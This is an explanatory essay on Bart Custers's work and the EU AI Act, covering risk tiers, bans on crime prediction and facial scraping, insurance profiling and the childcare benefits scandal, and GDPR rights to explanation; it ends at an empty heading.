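# Bart Custers on the EU AI Act and risk-based AI regulation

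## Bart Custers and the structure of the AI Act

Bart Custers is Professor of Law and Data Science at Leiden University in the Netherlands and head of eLaw, the university's Center for Law and Digital Technologies. He works on profiling, privacy, discrimination, cybercrime and technology in policing. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates uses of AI according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses, allows a longer list under strict duties, and imposes no duties on most. Many of the practices Custers has studied, such as predicting a person's behaviour from data about other people, now fall under this law or just outside it.

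### Custers's work and his comments on the Act

Custers has a background in both law and physics. According to his Leiden University staff page, *Bart Custers*, he was a management consultant from 2005 to 2009 and then a policy adviser to successive Dutch ministers of justice. Until 2016 he headed the department for crime, law enforcement and sanctions at the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. His books cover data mining and group profiling, discrimination in large databases, drones, and the laundering of cybercrime profits through bitcoin. He and his Leiden colleague Eduard Fosch-Villaronga also edited *Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published while the Act was still a proposal. Its 27 chapters cover subjects from biased immigration algorithms to liability in healthcare, and Custers's own chapter surveys AI in criminal law.

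Custers has commented little on the Act directly. His main piece is a chapter in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), a 728-page commentary by Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues, published on 14 May. The chapter covers the Act's bans on predictive policing and on facial recognition databases, according to the bookseller's contents list. On 4 July 2023, he discussed the proposed Act with the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to Leiden University's summary of the interview, *Bart Custers in Trouw on ChatGPT and cybercrime* (2023), he thought the new law would do nothing about criminals who use ChatGPT and looked to cybercrime legislation instead.

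Custers also discusses AI and law more generally. In an undated Leiden University interview, *AI can predict rulings, but beware of Kafka*, he accepts that software could draft a ruling, provided a judge always checks it. In 2025 he told Mr. Online, a Dutch legal news site, that expensive AI research tools could give one side in a lawsuit an advantage over the other. His papers on digital rights, liability and fair trials also go well beyond the Act. Readers have to infer most of his view of risk-based regulation as a whole from this related work.

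### Risk and the four tiers

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as worded in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands. *Risk levels*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, derives from this the working rule that the higher the risk, the stricter the regulation.

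The EU legislature estimated the risk of whole classes of use in advance and wrote the results into lists. A developer finds the tier, and so the rules that apply, by looking up the system's intended use, without having to multiply a probability by a severity. Providers assess an individual system only later, when they argue that a listed system is harmless or manage the risks of one they accept is high-risk. The Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses, but it must consider factors such as how much people depend on the outcome and whether it can be reversed.

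At the top are the prohibited practices of Article 5. The 2024 text had eight:

- harmful manipulation
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- live biometric identification by police in public places

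A 2026 amendment also banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Very few of these bans are absolute. For example, police may use live identification to look for a kidnapping victim, normally after a judge or an independent authority approves it.

A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law. *De Europese AI-verordening*, an overview by the Dutch law professors Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), gives toys and lifts as examples. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes.

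The provider of a system listed in Annex III can claim an exemption from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The provider must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Most of Custers's work involves profiling, so the exemption will rarely apply to his examples.

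Providers of high-risk systems carry most of the duties. They must manage risks over the system's whole life, use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, check those data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then test the system against metrics set in advance and reduce the risks until what remains is "acceptable". Article 9 sets no figure for acceptable risk, and it covers only risks that better design or information can reasonably reduce. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have fewer duties.

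The next tier carries transparency duties. People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in machine-readable form. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the tiers overlap. All other systems, from spam filters to computer games, are in the bottom tier and have no particular obligations. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems belong there.

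General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fit this scheme badly because they have no single intended use. As Meuwese and Wolswinkel recount, the Commission wrote its 2021 proposal for systems with a specific task, before ChatGPT was released. The legislature later added a separate chapter on these models. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security.

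The law's form also has a legal cause. The EU treaties contain no specific power to regulate AI, so the legislature relied on its power over the internal market and wrote a kind of product safety law, which Meuwese and Wolswinkel call a second-best choice. The AI Act therefore has much in common with the rules for lifts, although it protects fundamental rights.

### Supervision and the GDPR

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and the systems that a company builds on its own model. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists exceptions where national authorities keep control: cases involving law enforcement, border management, the courts or financial institutions. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as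 equality bodies, can obtain a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law, including the GDPR, in force, with two narrow exceptions. A company can therefore comply with the AI Act and still process personal data unlawfully.

One of those exceptions concerns a problem that Custers has raised. In the Mr. Online interview, he cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example of discriminatory outcomes and said that software to prevent them was still at an early stage. To test whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a developer usually needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a of the AI Act allows the use of such data to find and correct bias, under tight conditions. Since 2026, it has applied to providers and deployers of all AI systems. According to Lewis Silkin's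 *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had wanted a looser test, but Parliament and Council restored "strict necessity". For systems outside the high-risk tier, the article permits the use of such data but does not require anyone to look for bias.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules did not start on 2 August 2026 as planned because of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital rules. The law is dated 8 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives its number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and its effective date as 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

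The reasons given in the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) are delays in the technical standards that would show providers how to comply, and in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The European Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining how to classify high-risk systems, and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May.

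The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
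| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules for its category start to apply, its operators have no high-risk duties until they change its design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

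As of December 2026, the two bans Custers analysed in the 2026 commentary have applied for almost two years. But the high-risk rules, which would govern much of the other profiling he writes about, will not apply for another year.

### What counts as an AI system

All of this applies only if the software is an AI system. Leiden University's *What does the popularity of AI mean for the legal field?* quotes Custers as telling Mr. Online that "much of what is called AI is not really AI at all". He called AI a hype and described much of it as more or less traditional data analysis. He was warning lawyers not to get carried away by their new tools and was not interpreting the Act, but his remark bears on the Act's most basic boundary, between AI systems and other software.

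Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after deployment but need not. Much ordinary software also runs with some autonomy, so it is mainly inference that distinguishes AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count two kinds of technique as inference: machine learning, where a system learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based methods, where it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. The definition excludes spreadsheets, charts of past sales, classical chess programs, programs that only execute rules written by people, and predictors so simple that they only report an average.

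A small example shows what hangs on this. Suppose a city pays a hardship allowance. Officials draw up a points table: two points for each month of rent arrears, three points if someone in the household has lost a job. Five points earn the allowance, and a program does the adding. Now suppose that a supplier takes several thousand old files instead and fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weights which best reproduce the caseworkers' past decisions. The result might be:

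log-odds of approval = −2.25 + 1.0 × (months of arrears) + 1.5 × (1 if a job was lost, otherwise 0)

The program approves a household when the log-odds are above zero, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. A household with one month of arrears and a lost job has log-odds of 0.25, or about 56 per cent, and gets the money. A household with only two months of arrears has log-odds of −0.25, or about 44 per cent, and does not. In the officials' table, these households have five and four points. The formula is half the points total, minus 2.25, so both programs approve exactly the same people.

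The two programs may have very different legal status. The points table falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system because people wrote its rules. If the regression falls inside the definition, it is high-risk, because Annex III lists decisions on eligibility for essential public assistance and the exemption is unavailable to programs that profile applicants. From December 2027, a new system of this kind would have to meet all the requirements for risk management, documentation and oversight. A family wrongly refused suffers the same harm in both cases, but there is still a reason to treat the programs differently. Anyone can read the points table and object to it, whereas the regression's fitted weights may carry over the prejudices of past caseworkers without anyone having chosen them.

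It is disputed whether the regression falls within the Act's definition of AI. The Commission names linear and logistic regression among well-established methods in paragraph 42 of its guidelines, in a passage that excludes systems for improving mathematical optimisation. It adds that many years of use is one sign that a system is only "basic data processing". *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), calls that reasoning bizarre. ICCL reads the exclusion as limited to software that speeds up calculations, so a regression that decides who gets benefits would still be AI. ICCL responded in February 2025, when the guidelines first appeared, and the sentences it criticised are still in the version the Commission adopted that July.

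ICCL has the stronger argument. The regression learns from labelled examples, which is how the Commission describes supervised learning, and the Commission's examples include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. But a supplier who wants to stay outside the Act can point to paragraph 42 and to paragraph 49, which excludes systems whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" can match. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. According to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, deciding whether a given tool "infers" is expected to be complex in practice.

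The provider also makes the initial classification, and the Act's documentation rules give it an incentive to conclude that a program is not AI. A provider who concludes that an Annex III system is not high-risk has to document the reasons and register the system. One who concludes that the program is not AI at all does not have to do either under the Act, so a supervisor may never learn that the classification was in doubt. The GDPR applies whether or not a program counts as AI. It covers both the points table and the regression because both process personal data automatically.

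## Predicting crime from profiles and scraping facial images

Custers's chapter in the commentary edited by Malgieri and colleagues covers the bans on predicting that a particular person will commit a crime and on filling facial recognition databases with photographs copied indiscriminately from the internet. A separate chapter by his Leiden colleague Gavin Robinson covers the related ban on live facial recognition by police. Custers had studied crime prediction before the Act became law, and two earlier book chapters show what he thinks can go wrong with it.

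### Custers on crime prediction

In *AI in Criminal Law*, Custers (2022) distinguishes predicting where crime will happen from predicting who will commit it. For places, police use heat maps of past crime, which AI can extend into forecasts. For people, they use personal and situational characteristics to estimate who is likely to offend, including people with no criminal record. Custers sees benefits in both approaches. Forecasts help police plan patrols, and a statistical tool can be more consistent than a prejudiced official. But he warns that crime may move elsewhere, that some groups may suffer more than others, and that officers may develop tunnel vision.

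Much of his concern is about error. In *Profiling and Predictions*, Custers (2021) argues that accuracy has to be high in criminal law because a false positive can mean a false accusation. This is hard to achieve. Suppose 100 of a town's 100,000 adults will commit a burglary next year, and a program flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The program has classified about 95 per cent of the adults correctly, yet its list contains 90 future burglars and 4,995 other people, so fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged will commit a burglary.

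Custers adds that a profile can weaken the presumption of innocence, because officers and judges who have seen it may be biased from the start without noticing. The person profiled may not know which data the profile is based on, and so cannot easily contest it. He concludes that profiles used badly are "better not used at all".

In the 2022 chapter, he also noted that criminal law and data protection law strictly regulate how police collect data but hardly regulate how they analyse it. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it forbids one kind of analysis even if the police obtained all the data lawfully.

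### What Article 5(1)(d) prohibits

The article bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence, if they do so "based solely on" profiling or on assessing personality traits and characteristics. The European Commission interprets each part of this ban in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts.

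The ban applies only to assessments of natural persons, so it does not cover scoring companies for customs fraud, although it may cover scoring a sole trader. It binds suppliers as well as users, and it can cover a private firm that makes predictions on behalf of the police. It does not normally apply to a shop or bank that profiles customers only to protect its own business.

The ban applies only if the predicted act is a criminal offence. According to the Commission, a tax authority would normally break the ban if it scored all taxpayers for criminal tax offences on the basis of dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. It would not break the ban if it looked for irregularities in an administrative investigation, even if it came across possible crimes. Much the same model could be used for both purposes. A government cannot avoid the ban simply by relabelling an offence,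 because the EU's Court of Justice also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

The word "solely" is the hardest to interpret. The Act uses the GDPR's broad definition of profiling, which on a literal reading covers even a program that weighs fingerprints and witness statements. The Commission avoids that result by asking whether the assessment also rests on other elements that are "real, substantial and meaningful", above all objective facts established beforehand. A supplier who adds one trivial input to a list of personal traits would fail this test. The Commission does not say how much evidence is enough.

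The Commission settles a point close to Custers's research on group profiling. Police may build a profile of typical offenders from old cases and then apply it to someone new. The Commission treats applying the profile as profiling the new person, so the ban can apply even though the profile was built from other people's data.

The article ends with an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity. That assessment must "already" rest on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The police therefore need these facts before they use the software, and an officer who merely signs off on a score does not meet the condition. Having such facts usually means that a reasonable suspicion exists.

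### Traits, evidence and maps

The Commission gives the example of a police force that scores people for terrorism risk using their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, and assumes that such a system is prohibited. It takes a similar view of a tool that rates children as future offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score.

In one example, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups. Software then combines crime forecasts for the area with number-plate records of the suspects' cars. The Commission considers this lawful under Article 5 because the suspicion came from verifiable facts. The system is still high-risk, because Annex III lists police tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending using more than profiling alone.

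The Commission also allows tools that help a judge decide on pre-trial detention, including one that uses age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. This is a generous reading of the exception, which refers to involvement in a criminal activity, whereas the judge is assessing whether the accused will commit another crime. In effect, evidence of one offence makes it lawful to predict another from personal traits.

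OxRec, a statistical tool that the Dutch probation service uses to predict reoffending, shows the risk in that. Custers described it in 2022 as part of a system with growing influence on court decisions, and the Commission cites it in a passage about the opportunities of crime prediction. The Dutch justice ministry has since told the probation service to adjust OxRec or stop using it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. An investigation had found that the tool misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The service had been using it about 44,000 times a year.

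The ban probably does not cover OxRec, because the people it scores have usually been through a criminal case that supplies verifiable facts. The high-risk rules would cover it if it counts as an AI system, which is uncertain for simple statistical tools. But those rules start only in December 2027, and public authorities have until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. The same delay can apply to RisCanvi, a Catalan tool in use since 2009. Its designers meant it for trained teams, but according to the University of Groningen's *AI adrift*, judges and prosecutors who lack that training also receive its predictions.

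The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS) forecasts where crimes such as burglary are likely, and officers can use the forecast to plan patrols. The Commission names CAS as an example of crime prediction, but treats area forecasts as outside the ban because they do not assess an individual. If police add an area's score to a profile of someone who lives there, the system then assesses an individual and the ban may apply.

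The high-risk entry in Annex III that matches this ban concerns the risk of a natural person offending, so it does not cover a map that scores only areas. Such a map appears to fall into the lowest tier, with no particular duties under the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum is therefore too broad when it writes that a system which escapes the ban will be high-risk instead.

In the 2021 chapter, Custers describes how heavy surveillance of neighbourhoods with ethnic minorities fills police databases with their residents, so that software trained on those databases overestimates how criminal these people are. If two districts each have 100 drug offences a year, and police detect 30 in the district they patrol heavily and 10 in the other, the resulting map shows three times as much drug crime in the first, which seems to justify still more patrols there. Burglary forecasts are less exposed to this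 problem because victims usually report burglaries themselves. Postcodes can also stand in for ethnicity, as Custers notes, so a map without names may still direct police attention at one ethnic group.

### How the ban became narrower

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no ban on crime prediction. García Majado recounts in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that Parliament proposed one much wider than the final text. Parliament's version omitted the word "solely" and covered administrative offences and predictions from past criminal behaviour. It would probably have applied to OxRec and the tax authority's search for irregularities. García Majado finds the narrower final ban unsurprising, because several member states were already using such tools.

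Police organisations also lobbied. According to *Automating Authority* by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, European police chiefs publicly asked for exemptions in May 2022, while an informal group of senior officers worked on the text out of public view. An internal document obtained by Statewatch credits the officers' group with "important changes in the Council position".

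AlgorithmWatch, in *As of February 2025* (2025), calls predictive policing only "partially banned". It also objects that the Act exempts systems used solely for national security and lets companies export banned systems outside the EU. A system sold for both national security and ordinary police work must still comply with the Act.

There is a serious argument for letting police make some use of prediction. The Commission points out that forecasts can help forces with few staff, and García Majado argues that AI used for public safety can itself protect fundamental rights. In *Predictive policing*, the Dutch researcher Strikwerda examines the risks of CAS and another Dutch tool, yet recommends using prediction more widely, to direct responses to the right people and places as well as to deploy officers. Custers's point about prejudiced officials also supports this argument, since banning a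 flawed tool returns the decision to people who may be no better.

That argument is weakest for the systems the Act bans. A score built from nationality, debts and family size gives police little they can properly act on, so they lose little by giving it up. The argument is stronger for tools that start from a conviction or a concrete suspicion, but only if those tools work. Custers cites research on COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that collects 137 characteristics of a person. A simple formula using two characteristics was just as accurate, and so were people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Permitted tools therefore need proof of their accuracy, which the Act will not require from police suppliers until the high-risk rules apply.

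### Clearview AI and the ban on scraping faces

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by "untargeted scraping" of faces from the internet or security camera footage. Scraping means copying material automatically and in bulk. The ban covers how a company fills the database, and other rules govern searching it for a match.

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a service that closely fits the description. The Commission gives a similar example without naming a company. A program searches social media for pictures with faces and copies them, along with the web address and sometimes the person's name. It converts each face into a string of numbers. When a customer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the system converts that face in the same way and searches the database for similar numbers.

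The practice was already illegal under the GDPR. In September 2024, five months before the ban took effect, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview more than €30 million. The company argued, among other things, that overburdened police forces had an interest in its database. As the Future of Privacy Forum reports, the authority replied that fighting crime and tracing victims are public tasks and do not count as a "legitimate interest" that could justify the company's processing.

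Under the GDPR, a company can still argue that it has a legal basis for scraping facial images, and the regulator has to respond. The AI Act's ban rules out that argument once its conditions are met. It also covers firms that supply the scraping tool but never handle the images. The maximum fine is higher, at €35 million or 7 per cent of annual turnover, compared with €20 million or 4 per cent under the GDPR.

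The ban is limited mainly by the word "untargeted". Police may scrape the web for pictures of one wanted criminal or a defined group of victims. They may not collect everyone's faces group by group, because the Commission looks at the end result. The ban also doesn't cover a database completed before February 2025 and never expanded since, or a collection used only to train AI without identifying anyone. In those cases, data protection law is the only safeguard.

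The ban's effect on face search engines open to the public is less clear. AlgorithmWatch lists PimEyes next to Clearview as an example of what the Act prohibits. But the Commission considers a search targeted if the tool takes one photograph and searches the web for matches, and it doubts that the results form a database. PimEyes's position would then depend on whether it searches faces gathered in advance, which would make it much more like Clearview.

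### Live and retrospective identification by police

Facial recognition itself remains legal in many settings. Article 5(1)(h) bans police use only for identifying people at a distance, in real time and in publicly accessible places. Police may still use it this way to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects of certain serious crimes. A national law must first permit this, and police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and normally obtain approval from a judge or an independent authority.

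García Majado points out that this ban covers only the use of the systems, so companies may still sell them. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban, the feeling of constant surveillance and errors that affect some groups more than others. Custers raised the second problem in 2021, citing a 2019 press report that leading systems misidentified Black faces five to ten times as often as white ones. García Majado argues that both problems also arise outside police work, yet the ban leaves out border control and private operators. Parliament had wanted to ban live identification in public places altogether.

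The Act classifies systems for retrospective identification, in which police run recorded footage through the software later, as high-risk but does not ban them. Parliament had proposed a ban with an exception for serious crimes and prior approval by a judge, but that also failed. According to the preamble, live use is treated more strictly because officers acting on an instant match have little time to check it. That is a good reason where the danger is a wrongful arrest, but it doesn't address the risk to someone whom the software identifies correctly, since police can use weeks of stored footage to reconstruct where that person went and whom they met.

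## Insurance pricing and public benefits under the high-risk rules and the GDPR

Insurers also judge people by data about others, and they do so more routinely than the police. In Leiden University's interview on AI and court rulings, Custers describes two neighbours, at numbers 187 and 187A, who discover that they pay different amounts for home insurance because the insurer used a database to estimate each household's risk and rated them differently. Without mentioning the AI Act, he said, "Legally, this is allowed, although morally, we may take issue with it."

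### The neighbours' premiums

Suppose an insurer sorts homes into two groups of 1,000. In one group, 20 households a year claim an average of €3,000, which costs the insurer €60 per home. In the other, 30 households claim the same average amount, or €90 per home. If number 187A falls into the second group, the family there pays €30 more, even if it never makes a claim. In *Tell me something new*, Custers and Vrabec (2024) point out that profiles in general have this weakness, because a correct group average may reveal little about a particular member.

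The data may also be wrong. The Dutch company Infofolio collected public information about homes, such as their type and year of construction, and used it to estimate for insurers what the homes would cost to rebuild and what they were likely to contain. The consumer organisation Consumentenbond complained that these data had pushed up some households' premiums and were often incorrect, according to DutchNews' *Big data is boosting home insurance premiums, and sometimes it is wrong* (2018).

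Under the AI Act, the insurer in Custers's example would have no high-risk duties. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals only in life and health insurance. A model that prices home insurance therefore belongs in the lowest tier, even if it profiles every customer. The rule that profiling systems cannot be exempted applies only to uses already listed in Annex III.

The Act's preamble justifies applying the high-risk rules to life and health insurance by citing the effect on people's livelihoods and the danger of financial exclusion. That is a good reason to protect a former cancer patient who needs life insurance. Limiting the rules to these two types of insurance is less convincing when a household cannot insure its home at all, since mortgage lenders usually require buildings insurance.

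Other laws still apply to the home insurer. EU equality law forbids ethnic discrimination in services, and this includes indirect discrimination through a postcode unless the insurer can justify it. Financial supervisors can also intervene. The AFM, the Dutch supervisor of financial markets, examined car, home contents and liability insurance and found that almost half of the insurers earned higher margins on loyal customers in at least one product group. Some of those customers pay more than newer ones with the same risk profile. The AFM thinks this may conflict with treating customers fairly and plans to discuss it with the insurers concerned.

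Custers has been more critical of how insurers deal with fraud. He told the newspaper NRC in May 2023 that they decide for themselves whether a customer has committed fraud and impose sanctions immediately. According to Leiden University's *Bart Custers in NRC on insurers' role in fraud cases* (2023), Dutch insurers process about 12,500 fraud cases a year and report only a few dozen. They also enter the names in a central register to stop the same person from defrauding another insurer. In Leiden University's *Bart Custers on insurance companies and fraud registers* (2023), he calls for better safeguards because insurers wrongly register a growing number of people. Annex III does not list fraud detection by home or car insurers, so the high-risk rules do not provide those safeguards.

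### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Custers has cited as an example of algorithmic discrimination, harmed people far more than a higher insurance premium would. The Dutch tax authority, which pays the benefit, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay large sums. It selected applications for inspection using a self-learning model that considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, among other factors. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Software was only part of the cause, since officials also demanded full repayment for small mistakes, and the courts long accepted this.

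Annex III covers this kind of decision, because it lists AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, for example those that do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, as quoted in Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). A model like the Dutch one, which profiled parents, would not qualify, because profiling rules out the exemption. This would hold even though a supplier might argue that the model only selected files and that officials made the decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells also notes that human oversight alone does not earn the exemption, because it does not change what the system is for.

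Before using a new model of this kind, the tax authority would have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer and how staff will supervise the system. It would also have to plan how to respond if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of the listed systems for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. A home insurer is exempt, although the GDPR may require it to carry out a data protection impact assessment.

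An honest assessment would probably have identified the use of nationality as a problem. But the tax authority would only have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results, without waiting for approval. Article 27 does not itself require the tax authority to abandon the system if the results are bad. The Digital Omnibus has delayed even this duty, so it is a year away, and longer for systems already in use.

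### What the people affected can demand

Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. A parent who loses a benefit could ask the tax authority to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the parent's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions in which an official took part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so the family at 187A cannot use it.

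Article 22 of the GDPR covers more sectors than the high-risk rules but fewer decisions. It forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An extra €30 a year is probably not significant enough for the ban to apply, but a refusal to insure the house might be. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

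In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22's rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee at the end of the process. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores that banks used to decide on loans. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a data company whose score largely determines whether an insurer accepts a customer, or to a fraud score that officials routinely follow. Custers and Vrabec add that the judgment confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it protects people even if they have never objected.

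Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The SCHUFA judgment left open how much information this requires, as the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024) noted. The Court answered in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies GDPR rights on automated decision making and trade secrets* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company must explain, in terms the person can understand, which data it used and how it reached the result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be.

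The hardship allowance described earlier shows what such an explanation could look like. A household with two months of rent arrears and no job loss was refused because the regression put its probability of approval at about 44 per cent, below the threshold of 50. The city could tell the household that a third month of arrears would have raised the probability to about 68 per cent. The household could then check whether the city had counted its arrears correctly.

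A company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest* (Warthon, 2024) discusses two other reasons that public bodies can have for refusing access: preventing people from manipulating the system and sparing officials an excessive burden. Any restriction must be proportionate. The fear of manipulation is a reasonable ground for hiding which entries on a form trigger an inspection, but a poor one for hiding the use of nationality, which an applicant cannot easily change.

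| What a person can rely on | Home insurance | Life or health insurance | Childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before first use (AI Act, Article 27) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that a high-risk system is involved (AI Act, Article 26) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of the system's role (AI Act, Article 86) | No | Yes, for significant decisions | Yes, for significant decisions |
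| Access to one's personal data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with public-interest limits |
| Information about the logic (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | If Article 22 applies, otherwise disputed | If Article 22 applies, otherwise disputed | If Article 22 applies, otherwise disputed |
| Protection from fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Only if the effect is significant | Only if the effect is significant | Only if the effect is significant |

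The dispute in the fifth row matters most to the family at 187A. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, argue that people can also demand this information when a decision is only partly automated. An Austrian court has moved partway toward this view, ruling that companies must by law disclose the existence of automated decision-making or profiling to people who request access, according to BDK Advokati's *Austrian authorities interpret GDPR access right*.

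### Custers's studies of access and inferred data

Custers and Heijne also investigated whether people receive this information. They covered the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they sent 14 questions to the national data protection authorities and interviewed experts from seven privacy organisations. Twenty-one of the authorities replied.

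Seven of the 12 authorities that answered the relevant question said that companies generally disclose the category or profile they have assigned to someone. Only three of ten said that companies describe how the algorithm works, which the GDPR requires. One of eight said that companies explain the consequences for the person, including advantages and disadvantages. None said that companies release their code, but Custers and Heijne do not see this as a loss because most people could not use it. Ten of the 21 authorities had seen companies invoke trade secrets or intellectual property. The French authority noted that companies sometimes did so without explaining how disclosure would harm them.

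Custers and Heijne conclude that the right "does not function adequately in practice". Their numbers are too small to show how often companies break the rules, and they acknowledge that authorities hear mainly from people who complain. Only two authorities mentioned complaints about this provision, and each mentioned just one. One of these, from Spain, involved a bank that had refused someone a credit card and then given an incomplete answer about the automated decision. The authority ordered the bank to give a full one.

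They proposed that a company which withholds information should at least say what it is withholding and why. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling goes further by requiring the company to show the disputed information to an authority or court. It also bars national laws from excluding access to trade secrets as a general rule. In the study, Hungary reported absolute protection for trade secrets, including pricing. Such protection can hardly be compatible with the ruling if it blocks every request.

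An explanation is of limited use to someone who cannot change anything. Custers and Vrabec therefore checked whether each of the GDPR's rights covers "inferred data", meaning what a company has worked out about a person. All of the rights apply to data that people supply or that a company obtains from others, but many apply only partly, or not at all, to inferences and profiles.

The right to rectification is easier to use for recorded facts than for predictions. The family can have the insurer correct a wrong year of construction for 187A. They have no way to check an estimate that the chance of a claim is 3 per cent, and a year without a claim does not disprove it. Custers and Vrabec give the example of a predicted 75 per cent chance of cancer within five years, which a person cannot verify even after the five years have passed. The right to erasure also covers inferred data, but a company's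 software may make the same inference again.

Inferences can also reinforce each other. If an insurer uses both income and a credit score based on income, a low income counts against the customer twice.

Custers and Vrabec want courts and regulators to interpret the rights according to their purpose, which is to give people control, and so to apply them to inferred data. They reject the objection that retrieving the data is too much work, because a company that can retrieve a score to make a decision can also retrieve it for the customer. Their argument is persuasive for access but less so for rectification, because even a court that interpreted the rights broadly would need a standard for deciding when a probability is incorrect, and they do not provide one.

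### New digital rights

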